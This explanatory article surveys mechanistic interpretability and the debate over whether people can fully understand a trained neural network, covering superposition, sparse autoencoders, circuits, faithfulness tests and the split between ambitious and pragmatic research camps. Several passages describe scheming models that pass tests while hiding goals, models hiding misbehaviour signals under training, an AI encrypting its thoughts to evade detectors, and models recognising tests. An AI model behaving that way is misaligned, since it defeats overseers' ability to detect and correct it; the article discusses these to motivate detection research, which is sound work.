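# Can a Trained Neural Network Be Fully Understood by People?

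## What it would mean to understand a whole model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts and steps produce its outputs. Today's AI systems, including the language models behind chat assistants, are built on neural networks whose internal numbers are set by an automatic procedure called training, rather than by hand. Some researchers hope to move from explaining single behaviours to full-model comprehension, an account of every part of a trained model that is good enough for people to answer any question about what it does and why. Others think this is impossible, or aim for mathematical explanations that only machines will read. They disagree partly because "understand" can mean several quite different things.

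### What is inside a trained language model

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how engineers train one. They start with random values for the weights, or parameters, which set the strength of the connections in the network. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights. The engineers then run the network on a great deal of text, and after each attempt to predict the next word, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the engineers stop and the weights stay fixed.

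Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes from its weights and one particular input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that arranges this computation in layers. For each token the model carries along a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as

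h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h is what enters the layer and h″ is what leaves it. The term Attn stands for a set of attention heads. Each head computes how much every position in the text should draw on the other positions, and moves information between them accordingly. The term MLP (multi-layer perceptron) stands for a block of neurons that works on each position separately. A neuron multiplies the numbers in h′ by its own weights and adds up the results; in the simplest design it outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Further weights determine what that output adds to the stream. Since heads and neurons only ever add, the final list equals the starting list plus everything they have written, and researchers can ask what each part contributed.

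Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number the model computes. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers are still not an explanation. Running the model on a new prompt shows how it responds to that prompt, but not why.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts modern AIs with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained numbers and generated many more as it ran, but its engineers could have said exactly what each one meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. The same page uses the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Somebody who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and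 a lecture on quantum fields would be accurate but wouldn't help them. Weights and activations are likewise too low a level for explaining an AI. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the related point in 2025 that a delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to, whereas nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a financial document chooses the words it does.

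Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give a more practical definition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their view, people understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. They divide the work into decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and checking the descriptions.

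### The parts, and how to test a claim about them

Neurons, heads and layers are poor units for understanding a model, though they look like its natural parts. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to stretch across layers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally. A feature is often represented as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers that can be present more or less strongly. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a chat model more likely to refuse a request when they add it and less likely when they remove it. Barez and colleagues caution that this may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

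The leading explanation for neurons with several unrelated roles is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using the same neuron for many features. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in *The Story So Far*: neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". An observer who sees only that neuron 1 is firing can't tell "cat" from "chair". Three neurons form only three pairs, so the arrangement gains nothing, but four neurons form six pairs and a hundred form 4,950. The scheme is useful only if few features are active at once, because different combinations of features can activate the same neurons. Among four neurons, for example, the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 together activate all four, as do 1–3 and 2–4. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons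 can acquire several roles even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. From an activation vector h it computes a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and from z it computes a reconstruction D(z). In the standard version, training minimises the average of

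‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large body of text. The left-hand term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises the total strength of the features used, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the three neurons of the toy example show activations of 2, 1 and 1. An autoencoder with "cat", "chair" and "bread" in its dictionary would rewrite this as one cat plus one chair. Real dictionaries come without labels, so a person or another AI model has to work out what an entry stands for from the texts that activate it. Whatever the reconstruction misses belongs to the unexplained remainder, the part of a model's computation that an explanation leaves out.

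A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Circuits are how a network gets from one of the features it represents to another. A well-known example is the induction circuit, which uses two attention heads to continue repeated phrases. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Lindqvist" and later repeats "Marta". A head in an early layer has recorded at each position which word came before it, so the position of "Lindqvist" is marked "preceded by Marta". A head in a later layer, working at the second "Marta", attends to the position with that mark and copies the word there, which makes "Lindqvist" the likely next word.

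An explanation of this kind can be plausible but wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network really computes, and researchers test it by intervening on the network's parts. Decoding a concept from the activations is weaker evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that a concept can be decodable from a model's activations without the model's computations depending on it. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives an example from image classifiers. The layer just before the one with a dog-head detector has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog head very accurately, so a simple classifier trained on that earlier layer will seem to have found a dog-head detector, even though the network doesn't have one until the next layer.

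Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked a language model for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. They found a representation of France in the activations, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with a wrong country, such as China, the model gave that country's currency. This result is much better evidence that the model uses the representation than finding it in the activations. Null results are harder to interpret, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a part that researchers have switched off. A part may matter even if removing it changes nothing.

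### Four meanings of "full understanding"

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that the goal of the ambitious programme is to "fully understand how neural networks work", but concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. The first comment under the essay distinguishes several possible meanings, and the comparison with Deep Blue suggests another.

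Understanding a whole model could mean that one person knows the full account of it and can answer arbitrary questions from it, as the writer of a short program can. This is realistic for a single circuit, and Gao says that some of his team's circuits are simple enough to understand fully with a day's work. The commenter called it unattainable for a whole AI system, because reality is very detailed, AI systems take on a lot of that detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind.

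A person could understand a model by **looking things up**, which means they can answer any specific question, given plenty of time, by studying the relevant part of the account. Olah describes something similar when he compares a network to a large database, which people can understand in an important sense because it has a structure, however many entries it has. His evidence is that features in vision models come in families whose members differ only in a property such as orientation, scale or hue, so someone who understands the family can skip most of the members. The commenter doubted that looking things up is much easier than holding everything in mind, since a perfect answer also requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

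Understanding a whole model could mean knowing the principles well enough to write such a system by hand, without training. Today's engineers know the training recipe, which can be quite short, but they can't learn from it what the finished weights do. Knowing the principles is also different from having a complete manual for one model. A person could know how to write a program that converses and not know that a particular network has picked up a false belief or a hidden goal, while someone who has read the manual for that network might still be unable to design another.

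Understanding a whole model could mean that a machine holds the full account of it and people ask the machine questions. Olah compares this to the four colour theorem, which computers have proved but whose proof humans cannot follow. He would prefer to have humans do the analysis if at all possible, partly as a matter of taste and partly because it is unclear whether people should trust an AI system to audit others.

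The machine could take very different forms. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), published at Oxford, opens with the example of a family doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis, and discusses methods that let users query and edit models in natural language. Activation verbalizers, which are networks trained to describe another model's activations in plain English, already do part of this. But Astral Codex Ten points out that a verbalizer is itself a black box. It gives answers but contains no explanation that anyone could inspect, so it is a rather weak example of understanding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead has in mind a formal explanation together with an algorithm that computes estimates from it.

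People in this debate do not all want the same kind of understanding from this list. Those who think full reverse engineering is achievable mostly mean that people could look up answers about a model in an account assembled from circuits, which a person can hold in mind one at a time. Gao hopes that small models will reveal recurring motifs and so teach researchers how to make larger interpretable ones, which is closer to being able to build a model by hand. Those who think full human understanding is out of reach deny that people will ever hold a large model in mind or reliably look up every answer about it. They want partial understanding, and judge it by how much it helps with specific safety tasks.

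Researchers who want to turn understanding into proofs start by looking up how the relevant part of the network works. A person or program has to know this, because that knowledge makes a proof about the network shorter than a check of every input. A reader can then rely on the theorem without studying the network. ARC supported early work of this kind, and in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* it describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, using a mathematical explanation instead of one in natural language.

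ARC's approach is the clearest case of asking a machine. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that the explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, gave the example of a chess-playing AI in the comments to *Returning to ARC* (2026). The explanation would certainly not teach a human the rules of chess, and nobody would ever learn from it, in words, that the AI "is not trying". But a person who asked how likely the AI was to win a given game would get a lower probability for games in which it was not trying.

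### From the Circuits work to the split of 2025

Researchers were studying parts of neural networks well before anyone proposed to explain a whole one. By 2014 they had shown that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges and that deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Soon afterwards they found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. The goal of explaining a whole network took shape in 2020 with Circuits, a series of articles by Chris Olah and colleagues, mostly about an image classifier named InceptionV1. They described networks as features connected by understandable algorithms, and argued that statements about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning. With enough effort, they thought, researchers might break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. If different networks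 learned the same features, one could also imagine a "periodic table of visual features".

Researchers then applied the approach to language models and described the induction circuit in 2022. Superposition kept them from going much further, and Olah wrote his 2023 essay to describe what lay beyond that obstacle. For safety, he wanted to be able to claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate people. Such claims are about the worst case, while machine learning normally deals with average behaviour. By enumerating a complete set of features, researchers might be able to make claims about all of a model's behaviour, though he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

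Sparse autoencoders made understanding a whole model seem more achievable. In 2023 they produced readable features from a model with 512 neurons, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying them to models with billions of parameters. Confidence then fell again. In September 2025, introducing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Work on that vision continued, however. In November, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) described language models trained with most of their weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

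The split became public at the start of December 2025, when Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. Gao published a defence of the ambitious approach within days. Later that month, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* described a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability, and both camps now go by those names. Barez and colleagues count them as two of six research orientations in the field. Christiano places ARC close to the ambitious side. He admits he is biased, but he considers ARC's agenda the most promising way to achieve the ambitious goal, even though he does not expect people to read the explanations.

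## The case for aiming at full reverse engineering

Ambitious interpretability is research that aims to understand a whole model. Its defenders argue that methods based on partial understanding will eventually stop working, and that researchers can already tell whether they are making progress towards a fuller understanding.

### Why patches may not last

Gao first argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people can learn little from a model's behaviour. He compares studying behaviour to looking for mistakes in software by adding lines that print a few values while the program runs. Each run gives only a few bits of information, and the results can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program at any line and look at all of its variables. Programmers who start using one discover wrong assumptions they had been making.

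This matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Gao's example is scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while pretending to cooperate. A scheming model that expects a test will answer like a well-meaning one, so more such tests won't distinguish the two, but examining their internal mechanisms might. The debugger analogy is imperfect, because a debugger shows variables that a programmer defined and named, whereas researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability would have to supply the names themselves.

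His second argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that still applies when the models change. Gao likens a safety method that works for unknown reasons to broken software that someone fixed by changing vaguely relevant settings until it ran again. Nobody can predict when such a fix will fail. If researchers know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working, or they at least have a chance of seeing the failure coming. He thinks many pragmatic approaches will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

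A sympathetic commenter under the essay gave a more specific reason to expect this. Many safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour inside a model and select or train models to reduce it. This also rewards models that hide the signal. Developers can slow this down, for example by using the signal to choose between models instead of training against it directly, but the commenter expects such methods to be useful only up to a point. With a fuller understanding, developers could find and correct the cause of the problem.

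How much understanding one network helps people understand others depends on how similar the networks are. Olah uses the term "universality" for the same features and circuits appearing in different networks, and compares it to biology. If every species had cells with completely different parts, biologists might stop studying cells in general and study only a few important species. Researchers have found many of the same features in a range of vision models, and Olah expects universality to hold to at least some extent. If it mostly failed, a complete account of one model would be out of date as soon as the developer replaced that model.

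### Progress on tests that every method fails

Gao thinks researchers can measure progress without a precise definition of full understanding, much as AI companies have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of AGI. He proposes two kinds of test.

One test is for descriptions of features. Suppose researchers describe a feature as "names of rivers". A person or model that sees only this description and a text predicts how active the feature will be at each word, and the researchers replace the real activations in the running network with these predictions. If the feature also responds to canals, the predictions will be wrong where the text mentions canals, and the network's performance may drop.

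The other kind of test is for circuits, and its strict version is causal scrubbing. Researchers replace an activation with one recorded on a different input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the proposed explanation is right. In the induction circuit, for example, the early head is supposed to mark "Lindqvist" only as "preceded by Marta", so researchers should be able to replace its output there with its output at "Berg" in a text about Marta Berg. If the network still continues the original text with "Lindqvist", the explanation has passed one test.

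Most researchers use easier tests, such as mean ablation, in which they set everything outside the proposed circuit to its average value and check whether the behaviour survives. The choice of average matters because an average over examples of one task still contains information about that task. Gao's team averages over the whole body of training text. This is somewhat stricter, but Gao accepts that it is still weaker than full causal scrubbing.

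Every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest metrics yet devised. Gao still thinks the work is worth pursuing, and that progress means passing stricter and stricter tests. He sees incentives as the problem, because researchers who hold themselves to a higher standard may produce a paper that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

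This defence is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, because a test that every method fails can't rank the methods or show how far the best one is from passing. For now the useful feedback comes from the easier tests, and a method could improve on those for years while still scoring zero on the strict ones.

Researchers have made progress on the easier tests. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in all, and they didn't attempt to explain the MLP blocks. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in weight-sparse transformers that it trained to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the techniques can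 be extended to existing models.

### From an interpretable GPT-1 to larger models

The next goal on Gao's route is an "interpretable GPT-1", a model as capable as GPT-1 that people could understand. OpenAI released GPT-1, a language model with about 117 million parameters, in 2018. Researchers would design good interpretability metrics and improve their models on those metrics until they had an interpretable model this capable. Motifs, which are patterns that appear in many of this model's circuits, could make their methods more efficient and help them build an interpretable GPT-2, and then larger models.

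This plan can succeed even if training sparse models does not work at the largest scale. Gao values the method for small models because it assumes little about what researchers will find, and he expects other methods to take over later. But a model with a trillion parameters is more than 8,000 times the size of GPT-1, and the plan assumes that what researchers learn at each size makes the next one feasible to understand. Another commenter would start even smaller, fully understanding one-layer models before moving on to two layers.

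Researchers could also try to explain a narrow slice of an existing large model. They would train a sparse model whose internal representations match the large model's on a particular kind of text, and then study the sparse model. A mathematician in the comments objected that there might be a good explanation for every small region of the data but no single explanation that covers all of them. In that case, researchers could explain every slice and still be unable to explain the whole model.

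### Listing every feature

Olah's group at Anthropic has pursued enumerative safety, the idea of basing safety claims on a complete set of a model's features. Researchers would list every feature and check that none is dangerous.

Showing by testing that a model never lies would require trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, so testing can cover only a tiny sample. A list of features is much shorter than a list of the situations in which they occur. A hundred features that can each be on or off have about 10^30 combinations, but listing the features takes only a hundred lines. Olah argues that people can hope to understand a network only if they can reason about its features independently.

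The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores features across shared neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins with an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Anyone could list the features of such a network by listing its neurons. In a network with superposition, researchers first have to find the features, and they need some reason to believe they have found them all, because one they missed could be dangerous.

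In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features.

A complete list of features would still need interpreting. A model has to represent deception to understand novels and court reports, so a "deception" feature doesn't prove that the model deceives anyone. The safety claim would have to be about what the feature does, for instance that it never influences what the model tells its user. Establishing that requires understanding the circuits as well as the features, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits.

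### Hopes for larger-scale structure

Nobody could read a billion unrelated entries. Olah hopes that the entries are related, and that researchers can group features into something simpler, just as they group activations into features. He first cites the families of visual features mentioned earlier, and adds that the circuits behind a family follow the same pattern as its members. His group also saw signs of families in language models, where some neurons seemed to respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 1,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, it would have 20,000 features, but a reader would need only the two lists, 1,020 entries in total, and the rule for combining them. Any exceptions would make the description longer.

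The connections between features may also reveal how they are organised. In image classifiers whose designers split some layers into separate branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch. A small experiment suggested that the same grouping exists in networks without branches. Olah compares the circuits research so far to the study of tiny veins, and wonders whether networks also have larger structures, like a heart or a respiratory system. He doesn't expect people to work at the level of single circuits forever, just as mathematicians don't write out every proof from the axioms. They would use the low-level account to check higher-level claims.

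Most of this evidence comes from vision models. Olah attributes the lack of comparable findings in language models to superposition. He argues that a network does best to store unrelated features together, because they interfere with each other least, and that this hides the groupings. That is plausible, but the hope of finding larger-scale structure is still least tested in language models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

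In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that superposition was largely a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, went back to InceptionV1, the image classifier he had studied with Olah in the original circuits research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%.

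He explains most of the apparent mixtures as one meaning growing into a neighbouring one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If he is right, researchers could find a model's features by listing its neurons, without needing a sparse autoencoder.

The essay has doubters. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's percentages, which measure only how many neurons researchers can match to what they respond to. Knowing how neurons work together to produce an answer would be a much greater achievement.

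### Anthropic's target for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagines a check-up for AI, something like an MRI scan, that would have a high probability of finding faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct the faults, and scan it again.

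His forecast was more cautious than the company's goal. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Part of his evidence was that researchers had begun to trace circuits in language models. When somebody asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". He also described an exercise in which one team gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tools were necessary, and the fault had been planted deliberately.

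Meeting the target also would not require understanding the full model. A scan could detect most problems even if nobody understood most of the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without a complete theory of the body. And detecting most problems would not be enough for enumerative safety, which requires ruling out all problems of a given kind.

Anthropic's later public goals do not repeat the target. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets no deadline for interpretability. The roadmap reports that interpretability has become an important part of how the company assesses its models' alignment, and that all recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models) include interpretability evidence. But it gives no figure for the share of problems that these methods catch, so outsiders can't use it to judge how close the company is to the 2027 goal.

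The team's priorities have also changed. On its website, Anthropic contrasts its early work on mapping internal mechanisms with its current work applying its methods to real models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term agenda to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In the year before the update, it moved substantially towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

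One of Lindsey's reasons is a growing need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. This supports Gao's first argument, because unwritten reasoning makes behaviour an even poorer guide to what a model is doing. But Anthropic has responded by developing monitors that inspect a model's activations now, without waiting for a full account. Anthropic did most to promote the ambitious goal and no longer puts it first, though Lindsey's reasons are about urgency and don't imply that full understanding is impossible.

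### Wanting the engine and not the parts list

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, wants a different kind of full understanding. He wants to know the main internal principles of a language model well enough to sketch a program that could talk and that he could write himself, without training a network. He compares his failure to understand how GPT-4 can talk to a seventeenth-century scholar's failure to understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar would need an explanation of how a combustion engine works more than a description of every plate and cable. Bushnaq thinks it is premature to worry about how long a complete description would be.

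Such principles could carry over well to future systems, just as the principle of combustion applies to engines nobody has built yet. But they would not reveal a hidden goal in a particular network.

Several people replied to Bushnaq, and the most damaging suggestion was that the small set of key parts he wants, which would explain how a language model talks, may not exist. One respondent guessed that a short sketch of such a program probably does exist but would be disappointing and explain little, while an extremely complex account might be illuminating to anyone who understood all of it. The same person doubted that researchers working from the bottom up could answer Bushnaq's question without first explaining arbitrary parts of the model very accurately.

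Another reply was that he had the wrong length in mind, because understanding a network means compressing the record of everything it does on every piece of its training text. On this view, the seventeenth-century scholar, once told about sparks and how petrol ignites, could eventually be convinced by a frame-by-frame account of the car in motion. The remaining difficulty would be fitting the whole explanation into one person's head.

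Some respondents proposed a test on TinyStories models, which are very small language models trained on simple children's stories. Even a model with a single layer writes mostly grammatical English, though its plots are incoherent. One respondent suspected that it works mainly by predicting each word from the one or two before it, along with slightly more complicated variants of this. If so, researchers could perhaps write the program out by hand, but it would consist largely of memorised rules of thumb and might reveal little about GPT-4. Another respondent replied that GPT-4, and perhaps the human mind, may also be a collection of rules of thumb. In that case, the program Bushnaq wants would be little more than a very long list of those rules.

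### What the advocates concede

Gao admits that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", but defends the attempt as a big bet that could bring large benefits. Even in his team's sparse models, randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated. He says the essay gives his personal opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

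Olah thinks the safety programme has a significant chance of failing. It might be enough to rule out deliberate failures, such as lies, without ruling out honest mistakes, but he says it is very unclear how to define "deliberate" for a neural network. He also accepts that human analysis may be insufficient, in which case researchers would have to rely on AI systems to do the work. Cammarata describes his essay as a working hypothesis and warns that his percentages depend on how similar two meanings must be to count as one.

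Amodei concedes that a complete account might not be useful by itself. Even if researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits and had organised them well, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to make the model safer.

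## The case that full human understanding is out of reach

The first commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* goes further than Gao and argues that full understanding isn't possible. The commenter doubts that anyone could hold a whole AI system in mind, or safely look up one part of it when hidden structure elsewhere might overturn the answer. The commenter also argues that if researchers settle for answers that are only more robust than those of other methods, there is little reason to keep calling their work ambitious.

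### Too much detail for one person

Few people dispute that a large model contains more than anyone can hold in mind. This limit alone doesn't make neural networks a special case, since nobody understands a whole laptop at once either, and engineers still build and repair laptops. But nobody specified in advance what each part of a trained network would do. A laptop's engineers did agree on what each part would do, so one of them can rely on another's chip without studying it.

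Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the more general claim that explanations must grow with a system's complexity until they are useless. He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists seem undaunted by their own task. But nobody designed the weights, which are what needs explaining. Potts is right that researchers have an advantage over biologists, since they can record and change any number in a network. Biology, however, is a better model for partial understanding than for full understanding. Biologists develop drugs without an account of every molecule in the body, and they often can't predict how an ecosystem will change.

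Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that an advanced model can be compressed into an explanation short enough for people to work with. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation should ideally fit into short-term memory, which means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller and more efficient. They cite a similar remark by neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved that problem ages ago.

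A paragraph is a very strict limit for an explanation. A long book takes up about a megabyte, so a one-terabyte model is as large as a million long books, and an account the size of a small library would still be far shorter than the model. The argument is therefore much stronger against holding a model in mind than against looking things up in a written account. A short explanation also wouldn't imply that a model could run with little compute. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation would fit on a few pages, but no computer could finish running it.

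Their point about edge cases is stronger. A summary keeps the general pattern and loses the exceptions, but models need much of their complexity for cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those are often the cases where a system is dangerous. Suppose researchers had an account of how a model refuses harmful requests, and it was correct for 99.9% of them. It would still be wrong for 1,000 requests in every million, and an attacker would be looking for those.

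### The comparison with brains and weather

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. People can't fully explain their own behaviour either. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many unconscious influences went into the decision. If people could identify these influences, psychology and neuroscience would be far more complete. They also use Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI" as an argument against him, since a brain scan shows which regions are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

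The parking example supports the case against full human understanding less than claimed. Drivers have no access to their own neurons, whereas researchers can measure everything in a network, so the limits of introspection are a poor guide to what an outside observer could find.

They recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks helped to develop it, and researchers have used it to make models more honest or remove dangerous knowledge. In its support, they note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Weather forecasting works because the behaviour of individual molecules averages out, but a model's rare failures may depend on a few unusual connections. Their best objection therefore applies to their own approach too, since a description of large-scale patterns may miss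 those failures.

The choice between the two levels may also be less stark than they suggest. One reader replied with an experiment on a small language model that he and his colleagues had trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Removing a single feature barely changed the model's predictions in 13 of 15 cases. When the researchers looked instead for groups of features that were active together, they found five, and three of these had effects two to seven times as strong as that of the best single feature.

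Hendrycks and Hiscott base the rest of their case on the field's record. DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a set of components that seemed to carry out a particular task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Another example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The maps hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so they couldn't have captured much of what the network had learned.

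Potts thinks this kind of verdict is unfair to the field as a whole. The discovery of induction heads, for example, helped researchers design better alternatives to transformers. On safety, he largely agrees with the critics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits helped find the cause or fix the problem. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

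### Looking up the relevant part

The commenter's point about hidden structure matters more for predicting whether a model will ever do something than for explaining something it did. Suppose a model has refused a request and a user asks why. Researchers can record every activation from that run and intervene on the parts they suspect. They may still get it wrong, but they have only one computation to explain. Now suppose the user asks whether the model will ever agree to such a request. Even if researchers understand the refusal circuit perfectly, some other circuit might respond to a rare phrase and override it. They would need to rule that out for inputs nobody has tried.

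The commenter goes a little too far in concluding that the person answering would have to contain all the detail of the model. People can check a long argument piece by piece, and mathematicians rely on proofs that nobody holds in mind all at once. But checking a network this way is laborious because its pieces interact. The 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet form about 450 trillion pairs, and a person who checked one pair every second would need 14 million years. Most pairs presumably don't interact, but someone has to establish which ones. The shared residual stream makes this harder, since every later layer can read what any part has written there. Weight-sparse models have far fewer connections to check, which is a good reason to study them, but nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models that way.

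So looking things up is a realistic goal for questions about particular events, but a much less realistic one for guarantees about everything a model might do. Olah hoped to get those guarantees from a complete list of features.

### Is a more modest goal still ambitious?

An advocate could argue that a detailed account would make people's answers far more robust, even if not perfect. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this. Two practical obstacles are self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have disabled, and negative heads, which are attention heads that make the answer promoted by the rest of the network less likely. The commenter also asks how seeking more robust answers differs from pragmatic interpretability, which uses partial understanding to solve specific safety tasks.

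It does differ in what researchers would choose to work on. A supporter of Gao argued in the same discussion that a project should count as "promising" if it could produce useful results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of AI help, even if its results look very limited today. The supporter also expects a fuller understanding to be harder for a model to evade. Another participant gave the extreme case of an AI that encrypts its thoughts and passes every behavioural test. A detector for suspicious thoughts might find nothing, but a full account of the AI's weights would have to include the parts that do the encrypting.

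The original commenter likes most of the ambitious projects, considers many of them more likely than other work to remain useful for very different AI systems, and thinks the two sides may not disagree much about what to do. The commenter mostly objects to advocates justifying the work by how good full understanding would be, since it is probably impossible, and wants them to show the value of partial understanding.

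### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains that it turned away from complete reverse engineering partly because its own and others' progress had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and the team saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough to compete with the most capable models. Meanwhile, the most capable models had become harder to analyse because they now write out long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps. They had also become more interesting to study, since some now recognise when they are being tested, which hardly any did before 2025. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives special weight to the next two to five, since AGI might arrive that soon.

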